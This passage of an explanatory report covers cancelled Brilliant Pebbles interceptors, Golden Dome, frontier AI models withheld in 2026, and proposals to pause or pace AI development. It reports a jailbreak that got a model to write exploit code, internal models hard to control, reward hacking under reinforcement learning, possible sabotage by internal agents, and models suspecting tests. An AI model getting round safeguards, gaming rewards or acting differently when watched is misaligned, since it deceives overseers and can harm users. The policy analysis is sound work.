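The Clinton administration cut the budget further and in March 1993 renamed the program Advanced Interceptor Technology. The program lasted only nine more months, although new names had helped the Total Information Awareness work continue under another sponsor. On December 1, 1993, a missile defense official ordered all work to stop immediately. He wrote in a memo that the budget could pay for only one project on interceptors that collide with targets above the atmosphere, and not for "a separate space-based interceptor effort".

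The Pentagon kept developing ground-launched interceptors. These were a partial substitute for the space-based ones because they could also defend against a small attack, but they had to find the warheads after the missile had released them.

### What survived

Some Brilliant Pebbles hardware flew to the Moon after the program had ended. In January 1992, officials who feared that Congress would never let them test the interceptors in orbit planned a space probe, Clementine, that would use the same technology. It launched two years later, took almost 1.8 million pictures of the Moon with cameras developed for the interceptors, and completed one orbit without instructions from the ground. A computer fault then used up its fuel, so it missed a planned flight past an asteroid.

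Cooper said Clementine had proved nearly all the first-generation hardware in space. It did prove the sensors and computers, but it used them to photograph the Moon, which is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile. Livermore also kept the knowledge and used it in 2001 to propose a new class of miniature interceptors.

The idea also kept its supporters. The Independent Working Group (2007), a group of missile defense advocates, called for defenses at sea and in space and reprinted Baucom's history. The Heritage Foundation's *Space-based Missile Defense* still cited the old reviews as an endorsement more than 20 years after the program ended.

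### The money Congress refused

The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, but the Missile Defense Agency paused its work on space-based interceptors in 2003. According to its 2005 budget documents, reported by SpaceNews, the agency planned to resume the work in 2008 with an experimental group of interceptors called the Space Test Bed. It intended to spend nearly $675 million on the project over four years and launch in 2012.

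The agency cut its first-year request from $48 million to $10 million before submitting it. The House and Senate committees responsible for defense policy and spending all rejected it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Missile Defense Space Test Bed* (2008). The agency asked for $10 million again the following year, and Via Satellite's *Senate Panel Cuts Space Fundings* (2008) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had cut all of it. But Congress approved $5 million for a study that fall, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based BMD Work Gets Nod*.

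Critics objected to the plans behind the $10 million more than to the sum itself. An earlier budget document had described a test bed of five interceptors, with production of a larger number starting in 2016. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the project, argued that the plan would put weapons in space before Congress had debated whether it wanted them there.

Congress did not consistently oppose space-based interceptors, however. A later defense law required the Pentagon to develop a test bed, and a 2019 House bill proposed removing that requirement, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some pretty good work by Congress on missile defense this year*. The requirement did not lead to a working interceptor system in orbit.

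### Why the interceptors stayed absent

Until 2002, the treaty and the visibility of the hardware reinforced each other. The United States could not have launched thousands of interceptors without other countries noticing, whereas the Soviet Union could hide forbidden biological work inside ordinary laboratories. Even five interceptors might have caused alarm, because an interceptor that can reach a missile can also attack satellites.

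The visibility of objects in orbit offers less protection against a small secret experiment. According to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), the Air Force secretary disclosed in September 2026 that the United States already had "space control weapons" in orbit, which no American official had said so plainly before. These are not known to be missile interceptors, but the disclosure shows that other countries can track an object without the public knowing what it does. The Union of Concerned Scientists had also raised the possibility that the test bed's budget was shrinking because the Pentagon was paying for some of the work from classified funds, but no evidence of this has become public.

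After 2002 the main obstacles were cost and doubtful military value. The reason lies in a calculation that Stein and colleagues adapted from a 1990 paper by two supporters of Brilliant Pebbles, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller. In simplified form, the distance an interceptor can cover is

reach = interceptor speed × (missile burn time − delay before firing)

An interceptor with twice the reach covers four times the area, so the defense needs about a quarter as many. Canavan and Teller assumed an interceptor speed of 6 kilometers per second and allowed 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18 missile. With a 45-second delay, that gives a reach of 3,330 kilometers. But the SS-18's engines burn for only about 255 seconds, and Stein and colleagues consider 4 kilometers per second the most feasible speed. These figures cut the reach to 840 kilometers, so the defense needs about 16 times as many interceptors.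 Allowing another 100 seconds after the engines stop, when many warheads may already have separated, reduces that to about seven times as many.

An enemy could make the problem worse by building missiles that burn faster or by firing many from one place. It could also shoot down a few interceptors and send its missiles through the gap. A space-based defense might therefore cost far more to build than to defeat, which gave even supporters of missile defense a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

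### Golden Dome

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a national missile defense, soon named Golden Dome, that would include "proliferated space-based interceptors". In July Congress provided $5.6 billion for them, after refusing a $10 million request in 2007.

The Space Force is running a 12-company prize competition that could pay out $3.2 billion over four stages. In August 2026 the program's head, General Michael Guetlein, announced that all 12 companies had passed the first stage, a set of ground tests that differed between companies. Flight tests start in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Each company that can deliver an interceptor to a chosen point in space will receive $126 million, and the first to succeed will receive another $40 million. The new program has much more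 money than Brilliant Pebbles had, but it has not yet begun the kind of flight tests that Brilliant Pebbles was attempting in 1990.

Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and take three years. Guetlein has since put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, 60 percent of it for the orbiting interceptors. Guetlein says CBO misunderstands the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on it.

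TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's reasoning. To fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched together, the defense would need 20 within reach at all times, which would take 7,800 in orbit. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy roughly 30,000 over two decades.

| Estimate | Interceptors in orbit | Cost | What the cost covers |
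|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, late 1980s | 7,000 | $0.7 billion | Building them |
| Cooper, in 1991 dollars | 1,000 | $11 billion | Building, launch and 20 years of use |
| CBO, May 2025 | 1,300 to 2,000 | $161 billion to $542 billion | Building, launch and 20 years of use |
| CBO, May 2026 | 7,800 | $743 billion | Building, launch and 20 years of use |

The estimates assume different threats and interceptors, so the table does not measure how much prices rose. The early figures also came from people promoting the idea.

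The revival may not last. Guetlein has told lawmakers that the final system will include space-based interceptors only if they are affordable and the Pentagon can produce enough of them, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate*. The administration wants another $18 billion for Golden Dome through a bill that Republicans would have to pass largely on their own. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that this was unlikely.

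### What had changed by 2025

Older studies assumed that launching satellites would cost about $10,000 a pound, but in 2025 the price was about $1,200. The lower price reduced the estimated cost of earlier interceptor plans by 30 to 40 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome’s need for more SBIs may moot savings* (2025). SpaceX's Starlink internet service had also shown that a company could build and operate more than 10,000 satellites.

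Cheaper launches have made the plan conceivable, but further cuts in launch prices would help much less because the interceptors themselves remain very expensive. CBO's 2026 estimate already assumes a future launch price of $500 a kilogram, which makes launches less than 5 percent of the cost of the interceptor layer, or at most $37 billion. At the early-2000s price, about 44 times higher, launching the same weight could have cost up to $1.6 trillion.

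The threat had also grown, because North Korea had built more and better long-range missiles. Trump's order also covered attacks from Russia and China, but either country could launch enough missiles at once to overwhelm the system whose cost CBO had estimated. In September 2026 Guetlein described a narrower first goal of stopping attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on American leaders.

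Politics best explains the timing of the revival. North Korea's missiles and falling launch prices had strengthened the case for space-based interceptors for years, but the revival began when a president made them a priority and his party in Congress funded them. Nobody had solved the problems of enemy countermeasures and the short time that a missile's engines burn.

### Was there much to stop?

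Brilliant Pebbles never intercepted a missile, so its end is weak evidence about whether governments can give up a capability that already works. Cooper believed the first interceptors could have been operating by 1996 with full funding and no treaty, but the speed of the prototypes makes that very doubtful. Military commanders were not yet relying on the system, so Congress did not have to take it away from anyone. By contrast, intelligence analysts were already using parts of Total Information Awareness when Congress defunded it, and those parts continued under a new sponsor.

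Besides immaturity, the explanation includes the need for continued funding. Ground tests and old designs were of little use without years of further spending on rockets, factories and flight tests, which Congress could refuse in each new budget. Even a finished system would have needed constant replacements. For the constellation CBO priced, the Pentagon would have to buy nearly 1,600 interceptors a year, and if Congress stopped paying, most of them would fall out of orbit within about five years. The designs and the engineers' knowledge would remain, but rebuilding the system would require thousands of launches that other countries could see.

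## Frontier AI models withdrawn or withheld in 2026

Unlike Brilliant Pebbles, the two AI models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 already worked, and the company still had them after customers lost access. A trained model is a set of files, so its developer can shut down the public service and still run the model on its own computers to write code, test ideas or help build the next model.

Anthropic kept frontier models from the public in 2026, once under a government order and at other times by its own choice. OpenAI also did so that year, at the government's request.

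### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with classifiers added, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how these classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release.

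Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for the company, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off every customer that night. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

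The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed nothing special, because every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. The government published no evidence against this, though it may have had reasons it kept secret.

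The order is also secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never applied one so broadly. Some observers suspected the government was singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

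### How the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

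In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic did not say whether the government had demanded any of these commitments. Lutnick, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited only an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people.

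None of the four commitments limited which models Anthropic could train or how its staff could use them.

### What continued inside Anthropic

Safety research continued during the suspension. Anthropic tested the jailbreak and built a defense against it. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the new safeguards, so the department that had ordered the suspension was helping to study how to end it.

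It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's staff also kept using the models for ordinary work. In its two announcements, the company described cutting off "customers" and "users", and mentioned employees only to note that the order covered foreign ones. It had no evident legal reason to cut off American employees, and could have separated them from foreign employees much more easily than it could sort its customers by nationality, so it may well have let them continue.

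The evidence on the development of new models is better, though indirect. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Its August risk report covers February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and discusses a newer model called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. Companies usually take months to develop a frontier model, so some of the work on Model 2 probably happened during the suspension, but Anthropic could have finished the main training before June 12.

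The order may have slowed research a little, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to two of the company's best models for 18 days. Anthropic has not said how many people this affected. Losing internal access was unusual, since a delay in public release normally does not affect a developer's own researchers.

Outsiders could tell from a company's use of computing power whether a withdrawal had also stopped training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how the company allocates its computing power, but none are public for the weeks of the suspension.

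### GPT-5.6 and other models the public could not use

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 at the request of the Trump administration, which had concerns about cybersecurity. It released the model widely by July 9. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the request rested on voluntary agreements about testing models before release. In an executive order of June 2, the administration had expressly declined to create a mandatory licensing system for new models.

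A voluntary request caused much the same delay as the order against Anthropic, and it apparently did not restrict OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6. The limited release also let some outsiders try the model, while Anthropic's customers lost all access to Fable.

| Model | Who decided to restrict it | What the public could use | Who else is known to have had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Nothing | Most Anthropic staff from late February; about 50 partner organizations from April |
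| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Fable, except from June 12 to July 1 | Safety testers during the suspension; some US organizations from June 26 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Limited release in late June, wide release by July 9 | OpenAI's internal use is not documented |
| Model 2 | Anthropic | Nothing | Anthropic staff |

Mythos Preview was the first of these models. Anthropic's staff were widely using an early version more than a month before any partner organization got access, so the gap between internal and public access existed before the government intervened.

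### Measuring the internal-public gap

The best measurements come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, reviewing internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results, including a chart of Anthropic's public models and the versions available only to Anthropic staff.

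METR scored the models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one score for a model's general capability. Because the benchmarks vary in difficulty, scores can keep rising after models have mastered the easier ones. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because Anthropic also used internal benchmarks. A point on the index is easiest to understand by comparing it with the rate of progress, since it is not a percentage.

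In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used METR's chart to calculate the daily gap between the best internal and best public models from late February to late September 2026. The best internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points, or 5.4 points if Fable counts as unavailable during its suspension.

Those points can be converted into time:

months ahead = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

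One estimate in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Anthropic's progress at 15.5 points a year before its Opus 4.5 model and 28.8 points a year afterwards. A gap of 5 points is about two months of progress at the newer rate and nearly four at the older one.

The suspension raised Brinton's average by only 0.4 points because it lasted less than three weeks out of seven months. It must have widened the gap by 4 or 5 points during that time. This estimate is rough because the 5-point average is rounded, and it assumes that Anthropic's staff kept their best model, which the company has not confirmed.

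The average also depends on METR's choice to date each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. A small team may have had the model for weeks by then, so the true gap between what the company and the public had was probably larger. The calculation also starts with an early version of Mythos Preview, a big improvement on earlier models, and covers only one company, so it is not a good estimate of the usual gap across the industry.

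The index measures general ability, so it may also miss the skills that matter most inside an AI company. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which is less than three weeks of progress at the faster rate. But Mowshowitz saw a much bigger jump on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspected that Anthropic had not bothered to give Model 2 many general skills because it had built the model for internal work.

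The index also does not capture the effect of safeguards. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model, but when someone asks Fable for help with a restricted cybersecurity task, a weaker model answers. For that task, the public is further behind than a comparison of the underlying models would suggest.

Including the internal models also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The internal models released to staff since Mythos make it much less convincing to explain this as one sudden jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see that pattern.

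METR's estimate is still uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

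### Models that may never be released

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

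OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. In their replies, neither company committed to stop using a model it considered too dangerous to release.

"Far more powerful" and an average lead of about two months could both be accurate descriptions, though they seem to conflict. Brinton's calculation ended in September, and the gap could have been large at the end of the period even if the average was small. The employees may also have been thinking of abilities that the index measures poorly.

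Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. If progress gets faster, a two-month delay will mean a bigger difference in capability. The delay itself may also grow. Before releasing a model, a company has to build safeguards, prepare its cloud services and teach the model skills that customers want but its own researchers don't need. This work takes time away from building the next model, which may be worth far more to the company than extra sales of the current one. A company might also fear that releasing a powerful model would provoke the government or the public.

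Despite these incentives, Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to keep releasing models, even if they hold back the strongest. They need money for chips and staff, and a competitor can win their customers by releasing a better model.

### Withholding a model and continuing in private

Keeping a dangerous model from the public can make people safer. A public model may reach hundreds of millions of people, including some who want to attack hospitals or make biological weapons, while a company can know its own employees and record what they do. If misuse by customers is the main danger, it makes sense for a company to withhold a model while its staff continue to use it, though it still has to prevent thieves from copying the model.

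Withholding a model does much less to reduce the danger that the model itself will behave badly. An AI agent inside the company may have access to valuable code and computers, and it may help train its successor. Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misaligned behavior was more likely to come from internal use than from external use. Toh (2026) also argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view.

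Patel goes further, arguing that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when used to build new AI. This is right if the company is withholding the model because it cannot monitor or control the system, but the argument is weaker if the company is worried about malicious customers. A classifier that stops strangers from getting help with a cyberattack may add little when the only users are trusted staff, and the lack of one does not prove that the model will sabotage its developer's research.

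Withholding a model comes close to a real halt if staff use it only to test safeguards. But if most of them use it every day to build a better model, the company is continuing its capability work in private, even if its reason for withholding the model was sincere. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic was using its most capable models extensively for internal research and engineering by August, and Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that the company added to its products and systems.

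Delays meant to improve safety can therefore widen the gap between internal and public models. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues this about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, and tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development. Patel and Brinton go further and would require a company to release a model publicly before using it to build its successor.

Public release also gives outsiders a chance to find problems. Researchers at Amazon found the Fable jailbreak, and Anthropic then asked security researchers to look for others. Outsiders can examine a model that never leaves the company only if the company invites them to, as Anthropic did with METR. Even then, the company may control what they can publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the August risk report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI was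 speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but said in the private version, which METR could read, that a speedup of more than two was plausible.

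## What the cases imply for proposals to pause AI development

When a company withholds a model, its staff can still use it to build the next one. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would restrict that development work directly. Some would pause it, but most would only slow it, which supporters call pacing.

### What the proposals would stop

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The Straits Times overstated this request in its headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Anthropic said a real pause would need several major companies in several countries to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. It did not offer to stop alone, because its rivals would carry on.

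Anthropic's chief executive set out a more detailed plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of development, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models behave as intended) could now greatly reduce the risk.

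On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead suggested a law that would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days, a period a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

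Patel supports the wait but would make the company release the model first. No model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel expects this to expose alignment problems, alert governments to what AI can do and keep one company from gaining too much power in secret. The public version could refuse to help with AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own work. But then outsiders could not test its ability to do that research, which is the ability that matters most for self-improvement.

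The amendment would have immediately affected Anthropic, whose best internal model in November scored 6.9 points above its best public model on the company's capability index, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

OpenAI also supports pacing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" but would not stop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI.

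*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting computing power instead. In its example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to make AI more capable from 64 percent to about 20 percent, and uses most of the difference to serve customers.

The strictest plan is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.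 Members would also track AI chips and restrict research on better algorithms. The ban would cover models well behind today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted number of operations to train.

| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much better new model to improve later ones, for 60 to 90 days | Research with older models |
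| Patel's amendment | The same use, until the model has been public for 90 days | Research with older models |
| Pachocki's limits | Pretraining beyond an agreed level, until monitoring improves | Later stages of training |
| Dean and Larsen's cap | Most computing for capabilities research | Safety research and customer service |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Use of existing AI and small training runs |

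The waiting periods would probably delay AI progress only slightly. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

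*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result is not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers would continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In a shorter post about their plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent on capabilities computing would produce a delay of about a year.

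### The opponents

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown. US officials have repeatedly argued that slowing down would give China a decisive advantage, and some in the White House say Anthropic exaggerates the risks to hold back its rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would favor it.

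Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, though this does not settle whether a pause would work. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before its June report. A shared pause could protect the company's position, but it would also delay the products its investors are funding.

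Some opponents fear that a pause would halt AI development for longer than intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and that a pause would probably end it. The case of space-based interceptors offers some support, since they went without serious funding for more than 30 years after cancellation. But they had no customers, whereas AI companies could keep selling existing models under most of the proposed pauses.

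This worry conflicts with the more common objection that AI development would continue in secret. Both could come true for different developers, if private investors left while governments kept funding secret work. That would be a bad result for people who want a pause to make AI safer.

### Would a pause drive the work out of sight?

The objection that a pause would only hide AI development depends on four claims:

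1. The people, tools and data outlast the pause.
2. Somebody with money still wants the work done.
3. That sponsor can continue without outsiders noticing.
4. The hidden work is fast enough, and poorly enough supervised, to leave the world worse off than open development would.

People, tools or data outlasted the program in nearly every historical case. They were not always enough to preserve the capability. The designs for Brilliant Pebbles survived, for example, but still needed factories and launches. AI companies, by contrast, already have the chips, trained models and staff, so they could resume work within days of a pause or never fully stop.

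A willing sponsor has been the best predictor of survival. Total Information Awareness survived with one, while ADVISE had none and ended. Companies, investors and armed forces are eager to sponsor frontier AI, so this part of the objection is strong, especially against a pause by one company. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Claude in about seven months.

The chance of keeping the work secret depends on what outsiders can see. The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons program for 17 years because Biopreparat looked like part of an ordinary medical industry. Nobody could have hidden thousands of interceptors in orbit. AI development falls between these cases. A large data center is easy to find because it needs a lot of electricity and specialized chips, but one that trains a new model looks much like one that serves customers from the outside. A cheating company would therefore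 do better to hide forbidden work inside a legal data center than to build a secret one.

Secrets in these cases often came out through people, such as the CIA employee who told managers about the toxin project and the scientist who defected from Biopreparat. AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, so a hidden project might need fewer people than it would have a few years ago and therefore have fewer potential whistleblowers.

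The cases differ in how fast work proceeded once it was hidden. Topsail, one of the renamed parts of Total Information Awareness, received $3.7 million in its one publicly known award, less than a fifth of what DARPA had planned to spend on the same project in fiscal year 2005. The Soviet program, by contrast, grew enormously after the treaty banned it, which shows that a government that badly wants a capability can speed up its work in secret.

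Poor supervision is also a danger, as Peter Harsha argued about the research that outlived Total Information Awareness. But AI companies already use internal models that outsiders cannot examine, so a pause with inspectors could reveal more than the public can see today. Poor supervision is a much stronger objection to a pause based on promises, or to one with a secret exception like the one Congress wrote in 2003.

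### How much progress hidden work could make

Suppose every developer agrees to stop for 12 months, but one keeps working in secret:

hidden progress = length of pause × share of normal speed

During a 12-month pause, a developer that cheats makes 1.2 months of progress if it works at 10 percent of normal speed, and 6 months if it works at 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, the pause prevents half of that developer's progress and all of everyone else's. A pause that one developer violates can therefore still delay AI development, although it also gives that developer an advantage over those that comply.

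That reward could matter a great deal between countries. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries agreed to a 12-month pause, a Chinese company that started six months behind and secretly worked at half speed would catch up by the end of it. At a tenth of normal speed, it would still be 4.8 months behind. The argument about China thus depends on whether inspectors could hold secret work closer to a tenth of normal speed than to half.

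The normal speed of AI development may also be rising. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Improvement in general capability scores did not speed up as much, so it is unclear how much more a month of hidden work would now achieve.

### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

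Computing power is a tempting thing to limit because chips are expensive and easy to count. But better algorithms and data let developers get the same result from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years

operations needed = operations needed today / *g*^*t*

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) finds slower progress for small models trained using public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, data improvements made training 12 times as efficient and model improvements made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, those gains equal roughly 1.9-fold a year. The table applies both rates to a result that needs 10^26 operations today.

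| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold gains | Operations needed, 1.9-fold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, a sixfold gain each year, a training run that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in about two and a half years. At the slower rate, it would take about seven. To keep prohibiting the same capability at the faster rate, negotiators would have to lower the limit by 83 percent every year.

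The calculation probably overstates how quickly small developers could catch up. Many algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A method that gives the biggest companies a fourfold gain might barely help a developer that has to stay under the limit. A pause would also slow the research that produces such methods.

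Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given new evidence that limits on single training runs are already weak. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the growth in capabilities. As AI speeds up research, a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

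The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more. Kaplan also thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments and generating training data. A limit on all the computing power a company uses to develop capabilities would therefore be harder to evade than a limit on each training run.

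The draft treaty would also restrict research to address this problem. Patel and Han's results suggest that those restrictions would have to cover data as well as algorithms. That would be awkward, since thousands of companies with no plans to build superintelligence routinely collect and clean data.

OpenAI's proposed limit avoids part of this weakness because pretraining loss measures how well the training worked, whatever it cost. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876, where lower is better), yet it scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

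Companies under such a limit would have a strong incentive to use more reinforcement learning in place of pretraining. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's evidence is preliminary. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in tests, but the best-behaved one was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could manipulate the loss measure, but they would still welcome the limit as part of a wider plan.

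### What verification would catch and miss

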